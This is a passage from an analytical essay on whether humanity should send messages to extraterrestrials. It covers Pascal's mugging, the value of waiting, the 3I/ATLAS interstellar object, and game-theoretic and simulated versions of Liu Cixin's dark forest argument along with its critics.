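Another objection to letting a remote catastrophe dominate a decision is that it invites exploitation. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little you trust him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Threats work the same way. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, as in the largest estimate above, then reducing its probability by one in a quadrillion (10^15) would save ten lives in expectation. By this reasoning, someone could divert money from a hospital by describing a terrible enough catastrophe, however unlikely it was.

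Risk-weighting protects against extravagant promises, because squaring a tiny chance of a reward makes it almost vanish, but not against threats, because it roughly doubles the weight of a tiny chance of disaster. Maximin is even more vulnerable to threats because it ignores probability altogether. Someone can rule out an action just by describing a worst possible outcome, and can rule out the alternative the same way.

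One defence is to ignore dangers below some level of plausibility, as Gardiner's fourth condition does. Buchak points out that with any threshold, a trivial difference in the evidence can produce a completely different policy. A probability threshold also encourages people to divide up a risk. A thousand messages, each just below the limit, could together be far above it.

Another defence is to look for the opposite story. For all anyone knows, the stranger punishes people who hand over their wallets and rewards those who refuse. If there is no evidence for either story, there is no reason to act on one rather than the other. This works against bare assertions, but it works less well for contact, where people have actual reasons on both sides, such as the likely age of other civilizations, the difficulty of travel and what humans have done to each other. Those reasons may be weak, but they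 aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out.

Whether the case for caution about messaging is a Pascal's mugging depends on the message. It is one for the Arecibo signal of 1974, because physics makes the chance of any effect very small. Physics gives much less reason to dismiss a powerful beam aimed at a nearby planet. The risk then depends on whether anybody is there and what they would do, and the chance of disaster if somebody answers is unknown, which is different from tiny. Opponents of such a beam don't have to rely on a one-in-a-quadrillion danger. If good contact would be a tenth as good as extinction would be bad, they need to claim only that the chance of disaster, once somebody answers, may be more than a few percent.

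### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between sending and never sending. People can also send later, which changes the calculation. The value of waiting is what they gain by delaying an irreversible act until they know more.

Suppose that the chance of disaster from contact is 5 percent and good contact is again worth a tenth of what extinction would cost. Contact now has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045, so by that rule people should go ahead. But suppose they could first learn for certain whether the other party was dangerous, and make contact only if it was not. The expected value would rise to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, more than double. Even a small chance of learning this is worth a delay. If *q* is the chance that the answer arrives during the delay, and the delay reduces the value of everything by 1 percent, waiting is better whenever

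0.99 × (0.045 + 0.05 × *q*) > 0.045

which is true if *q* is above about 0.9 percent.

Waiting is most valuable when an act is irreversible, delay does little harm and new information is expected. A radio message cannot be recalled, and delaying it usually does little harm. Ten years make little difference to an exchange that takes centuries, although they matter to scientists who hope to hear from a planet a dozen light years away. Delay may even save money, since Haqq-Misra expects messaging to become much cheaper as space telescopes study nearby planets and provide a better list of targets. Delay may do far more harm in the case of artificial intelligence, because people who are ill now could die waiting for the benefits.

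Only the third condition is in doubt, and Haqq-Misra denies that messaging meets it. He argues that if the question about contact cannot be answered until we detect extraterrestrial intelligence, a moratorium cannot be justified by the principle of learning before doing.

His attempted proof fails because he translates the question about contact into one about whether a program halts, when he needed to do the reverse. He also misuses Turing's theorem. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for each of infinitely many programs, whether it halts. Whether contact would benefit humanity is only one question, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. People don't know which program is correct because they have no evidence about extraterrestrials, and Turing's theorem has no bearing on that.

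Haqq-Misra credits the astronomer Alan Penny with the informal claim that only a detection can settle the matter. That may still be right, in which case a moratorium "until we know more" would in practice last until a search succeeds, which might never happen. This is a fair criticism of any open-ended moratorium, although people rarely need to settle a question before acting on it.

Korbitz lists three discoveries that might justify thinking again: a true twin of the Earth, a second origin of life, and traces of an ancient technology. The first two would mainly affect estimates of how many civilizations exist, and would provide little evidence of how they behave. An old probe in the solar system would be more informative. If it had been here for millions of years and done no harm, it would be the first evidence of its makers' conduct. Senders could also listen to a star for some years before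 transmitting to it. A fixed-term moratorium tied to such observations would avoid most of Haqq-Misra's criticism. Anyone seeking to renew it would then have to show that more information was likely.

Since he thinks research cannot answer the question, Haqq-Misra offers three policies, each of which begins with an assumption.

| Policy | Assumption about contact | Messaging | Earth's future visibility |
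|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Net harm | None until a search succeeds | Lower than today |
| Assumed benevolence | Net benefit | Begin where the cost is reasonable | Higher, in the directions of the targets |
| Preliminary neutrality | Neither | Allowed if someone pays, until the first detection | About the same |

Some supporters of precautionary malevolence would wait to transmit until humans are more morally mature, even if a search detects a signal. Haqq-Misra replies that this could take thousands of years, and asks why such people would search at all. One answer is that a detection would be valuable even if humans never replied. For assumed benevolence, he reports the argument that older civilizations may have stopped using radio, which leaves younger ones like ours to transmit first. In favour of neutrality, he mentions that nobody has answered the few messages that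 could have had a reply by now. This is very weak evidence, because those messages were faint and have reached few stars.

The three policies leave out a position that many cautious people hold. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, contact in the running example has a positive expected value. But with *r*(*x*) = *x*², its risk-weighted value is slightly negative, and waiting is better than either making contact now or never making it if useful information may arrive. Someone can therefore believe that extraterrestrials are probably friendly, and even that contact is beneficial on average, and still oppose sending a message now.

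### The comet that might have been a weapon

In 2025 a few scientists applied this kind of reasoning to a real object. On 1 July, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen passing through the solar system. Within weeks, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, considered whether it was a spacecraft, perhaps a hostile one. They didn't necessarily believe it was, but they took up the idea because the exercise was fun and because the consequences for humanity could be dire if it were true.

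Their case rested on coincidences. The object's path lay within about 5 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, and they put the chance of that at 0.2 percent. It would also pass fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and the chance of it passing all three was at most 0.005 percent. It would be hidden from Earth when it was closest to the Sun, so a spacecraft could brake there unseen. It also seemed too large for an asteroid and showed no sign of the gas that comets give off.

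The 0.005 percent figure is the chance that a natural object would take such a path, not the chance that an object on such a path is natural. If one interstellar object in a million were a spacecraft, and every spacecraft chose this route, the chance that 3I/ATLAS was a spacecraft would be only about 2 percent, even taking the figure at face value. Nobody knows whether one in a million is close to the true rate. The figure is also suspect because Hibberd and colleagues picked out the three planets after seeing the path. They explained the object's distance from Earth as a way of avoiding notice, but if a close approach and a distant one both count as evidence, neither is strong evidence. They acknowledged that people see patterns in random scatter and that three objects are a tiny sample, and they concluded that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely to be natural, probably a comet.

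They did make a testable prediction. If the object or something it released were going to intercept the Earth, the best arrival dates were between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Nothing arrived. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a search that found no credible narrow-band radio signals of the kind a probe might use. Other observations established that 3I/ATLAS was giving off gas as a comet does, with a chemical make-up that suggests it formed somewhere cold and distant.

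3I/ATLAS was unlikely from the start to be a hostile spacecraft, but the possible responses required very different amounts of resources. Pointing a telescope at it took few, and was worth doing anyway to study a rare comet. *Intercepting 3I/ATLAS at Closest Approach to Jupiter with the Juno spacecraft* (2025) made the more ambitious proposal of diverting a NASA probe already at Jupiter. Hibberd and colleagues also mentioned defensive measures, while admitting that these might be futile. If a defence probably wouldn't work, its small chance of success multiplied by the tiny chance of an attack gives little reason to attempt it, unless the stakes are large enough to outweigh even a minute probability, as in Pascal's mugging.

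*The Loeb Scale* (2025), which grades interstellar objects from ordinary to confirmed artificial, put 3I/ATLAS at Level 4, the level at which signs of technology become a formal consideration. In *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, Szocik and Loeb (2026) stress that such a grade is a reason to look harder, not an estimate of the probability of aliens. They would spend more on an object only if new observations could distinguish between the competing explanations and were worth their cost, and would withdraw its special priority once a natural explanation was adequate. They also weigh the harm from false alarms, which cause needless worry and damage the credibility of the search. This rule is sensible, and under it 3I/ATLAS justified some telescope time but no further attention as a possible spacecraft once it was clearly a comet.

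A message can be sent next year, but an interstellar object like this one leaves within months, and any measurement astronomers fail to make in that time is lost for good. Institutions struggle to act that quickly. According to Taylor, Loeb asked the United Nations to help set up a protocol for responding to interstellar objects. The UN suggested the International Astronomical Union, which told him that forming a committee would take two years. The dates Hibberd and colleagues gave for a possible arrival were about five months after the object's discovery.

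## What does the dark forest argument claim, and what follows from its premises?

Every calculation so far has depended on the probability that contact ends in disaster, which nobody can measure. The dark forest argument is a way to reason about that probability from premises about what any civilization would want and what it could know about its neighbours. Its most worrying claim is that even peaceful civilizations might destroy us out of fear.

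The argument comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. One character proposes a science of "cosmic sociology" with two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Another character, Luo Ji, combines these with two other ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion.

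The chain of suspicion arises because no civilization can be sure what another intends. Even if both are peaceful, each has to consider that the other may doubt its intentions, fear an attack and strike first. The technological explosion is the possibility that a backward civilization overtakes an advanced one in less time than a message takes to make a round trip, so a weak neighbour is dangerous too. Luo Ji concludes that the universe is a dark forest in which every civilization is an armed hunter, moving silently and shooting anyone he finds.

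In the early 1990s, long before he wrote the novel, Liu used a 286 computer to simulate the evolution of 350,000 civilizations within 100,000 light years, according to Big Think. He represented each civilization as a single point, and the computer ran for hours. The results shaped his view of the universe as a kind of war machine, though the outcome of any such simulation depends on the rules the programmer chooses.

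Some civilizations might face a technological explosion among their neighbours even if those neighbours developed slowly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that less than an hour passes on board for every year that passes in the rest of the galaxy. They would live through a thousand years of another planet's history in less than six weeks, which gives them a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible rivals early.

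Parts of the argument are older than the novel. Brin's 1983 paper "The Great Silence" lists "deadly probes" among the possible reasons no one has heard from extraterrestrials. These are self-reproducing machines built to destroy other civilizations, like the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's stories of the 1960s. Greg Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* compares humanity to an infant lost in the woods, whose crying attracts wolves.

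Those killers are predators, whereas the idea that fear alone could lead to killing owes more to the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in a 1958 paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will strike first. It is named after Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people with no common ruler have reason to attack each other out of fear. Hobbes thought they could escape by agreeing to obey a ruler, but civilizations light years apart have no ruler to obey.

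Few people had applied this reasoning to space in any detail. In *MAD with Aliens?*, published five years after Liu's novel, Korhonen (2013) knew of no earlier analysis of a first strike meant to eliminate a rival civilization.

### Why the two axioms are not enough

Luo Ji concludes that a civilization should stay silent and that it should destroy any other it finds. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, examines these two conclusions separately by turning Liu's argument into a mathematical game. Ou checked the formal claims in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This shows that the claims follow from their assumptions, but no proof can show that the assumptions describe the universe.

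Neither conclusion follows from the axioms alone. Two civilizations can put survival first, compete for limited matter and still live in peace, for example if they can verify each other's intentions, if their defences make attacking pointless, or if a stronger power punishes whoever attacks. By Ou's formula, if strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, an enforcer who destroyed attackers 49 percent of the time would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

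To reach the dark forest, Ou adds five conditions that exclude such cases.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce agreements between civilizations | Peace through treaties and punishment |
| Nobody can verify another civilization's intentions | Peace through proven goodwill |
| Messages travel no faster than light | Frequent dealings, in which each side behaves well to keep the other's cooperation |
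| A civilization's abilities may grow explosively | Leaving a weak neighbour alone because it will stay weak |
| Striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival | Peace through strong defences |

The condition about the speed of light is certainly true, but how much it matters depends on how patient the civilizations are. Between civilizations 100 light years apart, an exchange takes 200 years. A civilization that discounts the future at 1 percent a year values the next exchange at about 14 percent of the present one, so the prospect of future cooperation would do little to restrain it. At a discount rate of 0.01 percent, the figure is 98 percent. A civilization that plans over millions of years might therefore find cooperation worthwhile despite the delay.

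The conditions about intentions and growth together produce what Ou calls the base threat, π. If *p* is the chance that the other civilization is hostile now, and γ the chance that a harmless one becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check, then

π = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − γ)

With both chances at 5 percent, π is about 10 percent. Ou then treats π as the chance that the other side attacks regardless of what we do. Ou acknowledges that this assumes any civilization able to destroy another becomes willing to. That assumption is bleak and doesn't follow from technological growth.

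The formal argument doesn't use the axiom about finite matter. Competition for resources may be one reason civilizations would be hostile, but the argument works just as well if resources are plentiful.

### The case for hiding

Suppose a civilization is deciding whether to broadcast. Let λ_R be the chance that someone detects it if it reveals itself, and λ_H the smaller chance if it hides. Its risk of extinction is ρ_D once someone has detected it and ρ_0 if nobody has. M is the loss from extinction, B the benefit of openness and C the cost of hiding. The expected values are

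reveal: −[λ_R × ρ_D + (1 − λ_R) × ρ_0] × M + B

hide: −[λ_H × ρ_D + (1 − λ_H) × ρ_0] × M − C

Subtracting one from the other shows that hiding is better when

(λ_R − λ_H) × (ρ_D − ρ_0) × M > B + C

The left side is the extra chance of detection, times the extra danger that detection brings, times M, the loss from extinction. If the base threat is 10 percent and strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, a detected civilization has at least a 7 percent chance of destruction, even if every peaceful civilization shows restraint. Suppose an undetected civilization is safe and broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 1 to 2 percent. Broadcasting then adds an expected loss of at least 0.01 × 0.07 × M, so hiding is better unless openness and the savings from not hiding are together worth at least 0.07 percent of M.

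Ou considers silence the robust half of the dark forest hypothesis. It requires only that some civilizations are hostile, that broadcasting makes detection more likely and that M is large enough. It does not require a chain of suspicion or reliable weapons.

The requirement about M is stronger than it sounds. In the formula, a civilization that broadcasts receives the benefit B whether or not anybody hears it. If the benefit comes from contact, it also depends on detection, and, leaving aside any losses from hiding, the decision depends only on the break-even calculation. If good contact is a tenth as good as extinction is bad, the 7 percent chance of destruction is below the 9 percent limit, which favours broadcasting.

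Ou reaches the opposite answer by taking the survival axiom literally and making M too large for any benefit to matter. A civilization that lived by that axiom would give up radio, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume humanity will never do. Less extreme caution can also favor silence. Someone who squares the chances of good outcomes, like Buchak's cautious student, has a limit of 4.7 percent and would also hide, but Ou's theorem gives no reason to be that cautious.

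The hiding condition also depends on detection making extinction more likely. If a friendly listener might rescue a civilization from another disaster, as Korbitz suggests, ρ_D could be lower than ρ_0, and hiding would then increase the risk of extinction.

### The case for striking first

The dark forest argument's claims about what happens after detection add more to the earlier calculations, because they imply that peaceful civilizations, as well as hostile ones, might attack.

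In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that first contact would be a Hobbesian trap because the two sides could not understand each other. They adopt a view of language on which words get their meaning from how speakers use them, so people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers in shared situations. Interstellar distances prevent this. Without communication, fear would push both sides towards attack, which they take to be the risk-dominant choice, meaning the better one if the other side is equally likely to attack or not. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's existence, and that it would be dangerous even to spread the location of an extraterrestrial intelligence.

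Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's analysis is informal and is modeled on a two-player game about the Cold War. They are also more hesitant than their conclusion suggests. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, quotes their remark that it "might be premature" to conclude that humans ought to strike first. War was the risk-dominant choice in their Cold War game too, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. They could answer that the superpowers were able to talk to each other. But a shared language would only partly solve the problem of trust, because a hostile civilization can also send a friendly message.

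Ou calculates when attack really is the risk-dominant choice. Suppose two civilizations have located each other. Let *r* be the chance that the other side strikes, *q* the chance that a strike succeeds and K the cost of launching one. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes successfully, so waiting has an expected value of −*r* × *q* × M. A civilization that attacks is safe if its strike succeeds. If it fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success, so attacking is worth −(1 − *q*) × *q* × M − K. Attacking is better when *r* is above the threshold

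*r** = 1 − *q* + K / (*q* × M)

When M is enormous, the last term is close to zero and the threshold is about 1 − *q*. If strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, a civilization should attack once it thinks the other is more than 30 percent likely to attack. Treating extinction as even worse does not lower the threshold further, because a failed attack also risks extinction. High stakes alone therefore do not justify attacking on the slightest suspicion.

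The calculation assumes that a successful strike always arrives in time to prevent the other side from striking. Over interstellar distances, two strikes could pass each other. An attacker whose enemy had already launched would gain nothing by striking, so the formula somewhat overstates the benefit of attacking.

Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If peaceful civilizations expect restraint from one another, restraint is the best choice as long as the base threat is below the threshold. If they expect an attack, they do best to attack. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning no civilization gains by departing from them alone, but only restraint is good for both sides.

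To find the risk-dominant choice, suppose a peaceful civilization is equally likely to strike or wait. With a base threat of 10 percent, the total chance of attack is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Striking is the better reply if 0.55 is greater than 1 − *q*, so strikes must succeed more than 45 percent of the time. For any base threat π, the condition is *q* > (1 − π) / 2. The table shows the best choice for a peaceful civilization when the base threat is 10 percent and a strike takes almost no resources.

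| Chance that a strike succeeds | If it expects other peaceful civilizations to wait | If it thinks they are equally likely to strike or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Wait | Wait |
| 45% to 90% | Wait | Strike |
| Above 90% | Strike | Strike |

In the middle row, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Ou uses a 1993 result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme to argue that both sides would strike. Suppose each side's estimate of *q* is slightly inaccurate. A civilization whose estimate is exactly on the borderline thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it thinks the other is as likely to strike as to wait. Extending this reasoning to other estimates leads both sides to the risk-dominant choice. The proof is sound, but it requires each side to know that the other faces the same choice, reasons the same way and starts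 from similar beliefs, which is a lot to assume about two species that have never met.

What peaceful civilizations expect of others greatly affects the risk to anyone they detect. With a base threat of 10 percent and strikes that succeed 70 percent of the time, a civilization that does nothing has a 7 percent chance of destruction if peaceful strangers show restraint, and a 70 percent chance if they all strike. The break-even limit of 9 percent lies between the two. So people who agree on how many civilizations are hostile could still disagree about whether contact is worth the risk, because they disagree about how the peaceful ones would behave.

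Liu's chain of suspicion is supposed to justify attacking. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a stranger will attack. The stranger may guess that you are worried and attack out of fear, which raises your estimate and gives the stranger more to fear. If each level of fear adds an independent 10 percent chance of attack, the estimate rises from 10 percent to 19, then to 27, and eventually approaches certainty.

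Ou originally accepted this argument but corrected it in September 2026. The estimated threat keeps rising only if some peaceful civilizations would attack on almost no suspicion, others on slightly more, and so on. If they all have a threshold of 30 percent, a 10 percent threat won't make any of them attack, so none has a reason to raise its estimate. Liu's chain of suspicion therefore produces an attack only among civilizations that were already close to attacking.

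### Simulated civilizations

Ou also tested the argument in two simulated universes, running each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps.

In the selection model, 100 civilizations inherit their behaviour. Each either broadcasts or hides. A hostile share always strikes, while the others either strike whatever they find or leave it alone. Signals and strikes travel at the speed of light. If a strike fails, the target hits back, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a descendant of a survivor takes its place and usually copies its parent's behaviour. Civilizations with more peaceful contacts leave more descendants.

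When 10 percent of civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 percent of the time, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in every run. The share of peaceful civilizations that struck others also fell, to 2 percent or less, even though striking is risk-dominant in the theory at these settings. The theory concerns two civilizations that have found each other, which rarely happened in the simulation. Most targets didn't know that their attacker existed, so destroying them prevented nothing, and strikes that failed or were visible put the attacker in danger.

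Striking survived only in a harsher universe, where 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 percent of the time, and no other civilization could see them. Even there, peaceful civilizations that struck others were a majority in only four of the twelve runs. With no hostile civilizations and enough benefit from contact, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

In the reasoning model, civilizations use Ou's formulas to decide what to do. They appear at random times and places, start small and grow, with occasional fivefold jumps in ability. Larger civilizations are easier to find but better at striking. Each starts by believing that almost nobody attacks and updates this belief based on the attacks it sees.

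Most of these civilizations also learned to hide. Among those that survived for 100 steps, a median of 10 percent still broadcast, and these were the ones whose experience had never changed their starting belief. Peaceful civilizations attacked a median of 36 percent of those they found. They attacked 68 percent of those at least five times smaller than themselves, 1 percent of those their own size and none that were larger.

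| Setting | Share of discovered civilizations that a peaceful one strikes (median) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in ability | 18% |
| Strikes more visible to others | 14% |
| Civilizations never update their beliefs | 14% |
| Strikes cost 100 times as much | 1% |

The two models differ on striking because they represent different situations. In the selection model, all civilizations are equally powerful, so an attacker risks serious retaliation. In the reasoning model, strong civilizations can destroy weak ones at almost no risk, and they do so because some of the weak ones might become dangerous. A Hobbesian trap, in which both sides fear an attack, explains little of this killing, since equals nearly always leave each other alone.

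This is the more worrying result for humanity, which would probably be one of the small civilizations. In the reasoning model, only 13 percent of newcomers survived for 100 steps, and most of the rest had not found anyone before another civilization destroyed them. When Ou made all abilities equal and constant, no civilization struck first and 87 percent of newcomers survived.

But the result depends on the attacker's loss from launching a strike, which Ou set at one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction. Nobody knows how much an attacker would lose by destroying a civilization across interstellar space. Newcomers and some established civilizations also broadcast in the simulation, so the dark forest would make signals rare but would not explain their complete absence.

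### Would morality prevent the attacks?

Ou's peaceful civilizations have no moral objection to killing, but some of those in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) do. Kuusela and Roy simulated two civilizations that gain technology over time and can attack, hide or do nothing. Being destroyed counts as −1. A selfish civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a mildly moral one loses 0.1, as if killing were a tenth as bad as dying. An attack always succeeds if the attacker is stronger and the target is within range.

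Kuusela and Roy then gave the stronger civilization reason to expect the weaker one to overtake it. A selfish civilization always attacked. A moral one that expected its rival to act at random attacked more often when it was more certain of being overtaken. But when it treated its rival as rational and equally moral, it never attacked, because it understood that the rival would gain nothing by attacking after pulling ahead.

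This restraint broke down when Kuusela and Roy kept both civilizations moral but made each think there was a 50 percent chance that the other was selfish. The stronger civilization attacked in 14 to 23 percent of cases when it was most confident that the other would overtake it, in 3 to 6 percent when it was fairly confident, and never when it thought this less likely than not. The weaker one hid between 30 and 50 percent of the time, although it had almost never done so before.

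The figure of 23 percent is weak evidence by itself because its error margins are almost 25 percentage points either way. The pattern is more convincing, because attacks occurred at every setting where the stronger civilization thought it would probably fall behind, but at none of those settings when it was sure its rival was moral. Doubt about intentions therefore seems to cause attacks between civilizations that would rather not kill, though the number of such attacks is unknown.

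Kuusela and Roy's model makes attacking easier than it would be in reality. Its civilizations know where the others are, strike without delay and destroy a weaker target completely. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that the assumption about known locations is clearly false. The model is therefore evidence about what frightened civilizations might do after they find each other, but it has little bearing on whether they would find each other.

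### When only one attacker is needed

With many civilizations, the danger could be high even if most were unwilling to attack. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse several games based on Liu's novels. In one, a number of civilizations discover the same planet. Each would gain *v* if someone destroyed it, but whoever does so incurs a cost *c*, so each would prefer that another do it. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

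In equilibrium, each civilization attacks with just enough probability to make the others indifferent between attacking and waiting. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the benefit. If 100 civilizations are watching and *c*/*v* is 0.01, each attacks with a probability of about 4.5 percent, but the chance that at least one does is about 99 percent.

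Navarro and Pereau write that "a world-killer will always emerge", which is too strong. If an attacker loses half as much as it gains, the chance that anyone attacks is only about 50 percent, and if it loses more than it gains, nobody attacks. They also assume that every civilization wants the planet destroyed, which is what the dark forest argument is supposed to establish. Their survival game has a similar weakness. Hiding is the best strategy whatever the others do, but largely because, under the game's rules, a civilization that reveals its position risks destruction.

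In this game, a volunteer also has nothing to fear from the other watchers, but Jebari and Asker (2024) suggest in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the presence of many unseen civilizations could be a reason not to attack.

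## What do the critics of the dark forest argument show?

In Liu's dark forest, civilizations hide and also attack any others they find. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, thinks it makes sense to hide but not to attack. He points out that earlier science fiction writers imagined civilizations hiding from a few killers, whereas Liu makes killing the rational choice for everyone. Other critics instead deny that the dark forest explains why astronomers have found no other civilizations. Neither point, even if correct, would show that it is safe to broadcast.

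### Getting away with an attack

In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen compares a civilization considering a first strike to the United States early in the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested to President Eisenhower that the country deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. Its reasoning, much like Luo Ji's, was that if there is always some chance of war, war will come eventually, and that a later war would be worse. (War is bound to come eventually only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink quickly enough.) The United States never did it, partly because of moral and political objections and partly because some Soviet weapons would probably survive and destroy at least one American city.

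Korhonen argues that an interstellar attacker would face the same problem. A civilization too advanced for anyone to harm gains no security by destroying others, and one that has something to fear from its target must also fear its revenge. Revenge would not require much technology. An object weighing a tonne and moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble would give only 12 to 24 hours' warning of a large probe approaching Earth at 12 percent of the speed of light.

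The attacker would also have old information. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. News of a target would take 200 years to arrive, and a strike would take at least another 200 to reach it, by which time the target might have colonies elsewhere. Korhonen calculates that five thousand survivors, growing at 1 percent a year, would number seven billion again in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but even that is short for an attacker that wants permanent safety.

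Korhonen combines these difficulties in one formula for the chance that somebody strikes back:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no avenger)

The four factors are the chances that the attacker identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third civilization willing and able to attack it. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure, the chance is 34 percent. Korhonen thinks risks this high would make most attackers hesitate, since nuclear strategists have treated the threatened loss of ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia.

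But the formula covers only the risk of retaliation, which an attacker has to compare with the risk of waiting. According to the dark forest argument, waiting is very dangerous. A civilization might accept an 18.5 percent chance of a counterattack if it thought its neighbour had a 50 percent chance of destroying it, but would not if it put that chance at 5 percent. Korhonen's figures are therefore most convincing for attackers that are only mildly suspicious. The Cold War is also a single case, and its two rivals could talk to and spy on each other.

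Another difficulty is that a civilization may have reason to attack a target that is harmless now but may become dangerous later. Strong civilizations in Ou's simulation killed weak ones for this reason, at very little risk to themselves. Korhonen answers that the target would have grown by the time the attack arrived. Unless an attacker already had forces waiting within about 100 light years and reached us this century, it would probably face a civilization established in space. This is a reason to worry less about distant attackers, but not about a nearby one that is ready. Korhonen also admits that some civilizations might be invulnerable, or might consider it a sacred duty to destroy inferior species whatever the risk.

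### Witnesses nobody has detected

The last factor in Korhonen's formula concerns third parties. A civilization that exterminates another shows everyone watching how dangerous it is, and some of them may decide to destroy it first. Korhonen suspects that the likeliest witnesses would be colonies of the victim, or even of the attacker's own species. A powerful civilization worried about aggressors could also imitate a weak one and wait to see who attacked. Korhonen concludes that sending messages is relatively low-risk, partly because a paranoid listener couldn't rule out such a trap. Korhonen advises more caution about sending probes to other stars, since a fast probe could also be used as a weapon.

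Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, shares the worry about witnesses but draws a different practical conclusion. In a passage that Dam quotes, Yu warns that if a hunter shoots a child, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter". Yu therefore revises Liu's rule and argues that a civilization should conceal itself to avoid unknown risks, and should neither eliminate nor keep observing the others it discovers.

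An attacker might still expect that nobody would know who fired. Witnesses discourage attacks only if they can trace them to their source, and even then, some attackers in Ou's simulation took the risk.

Jebari and Asker argue that unseen civilizations are a reason for trust. Suppose astronomers found a civilization within 100 light years. The chance of having one so close would be about half a percent if 10,000 civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, and about 40 percent if there were a million. Finding a neighbour would therefore be strong evidence of a crowded galaxy, unless life tends to occur in clusters. If everyone in a crowded galaxy attacked any civilization they found, neither we nor our neighbour should have survived, so something must be preventing attacks. In an interview with Andrews, *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, Jebari suggests that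 a galactic empire may keep the peace, or that attacking across such distances may be very hard.

Both sides could work this out without communicating, which matters because in an earlier paper Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis attributed the Hobbesian trap to the lack of communication. Restraint in Ou's game often depends on each side expecting it of the other, and shared evidence of a peaceful galaxy would give both a reason to expect restraint.

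The weak point in Jebari and Asker's argument is the inference from survival. Only civilizations that have survived can make that inference, however violent the galaxy is. We may also have survived because nobody dangerous has noticed our technology, since our radio signals have travelled only about a hundred light years. If obscurity has protected us, our survival is a reason to stay obscure. The argument therefore supports not attacking a neighbour more strongly than it supports announcing ourselves to one.

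### Why the civilization in view cannot settle the matter

None of these arguments shows how much weight unseen parties deserve. Dam gives a partial answer in a theorem about a civilization that has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilization wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Suppose one of the three choices is best when only the located civilization is considered. Dam asks how high the probability that an unseen party will act can be before that choice is no longer reliably the best. The unseen party might attack either civilization or help the one making the decision.

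In Dam's main example, a civilization must decide whether to strike another it has located, a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99 percent of the time, and a strike against it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The deciding civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. Over three steps in which nobody else acts, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking gains it 0.722 steps.

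Now suppose that an unseen civilization is about to destroy the aggressor anyway. It will then protect the deciding civilization if that civilization has held back, and kill it if it has struck. In this case, striking costs up to 0.9 steps. If *w* is the probability of this case, striking is still better on average when

(1 − *w*) × 0.722 > *w* × 0.9

which is true if *w* is below 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. No other behaviour by unseen parties could make striking look worse, so below this threshold striking is the better choice whatever they might do. Above it, some beliefs about them favour holding back.

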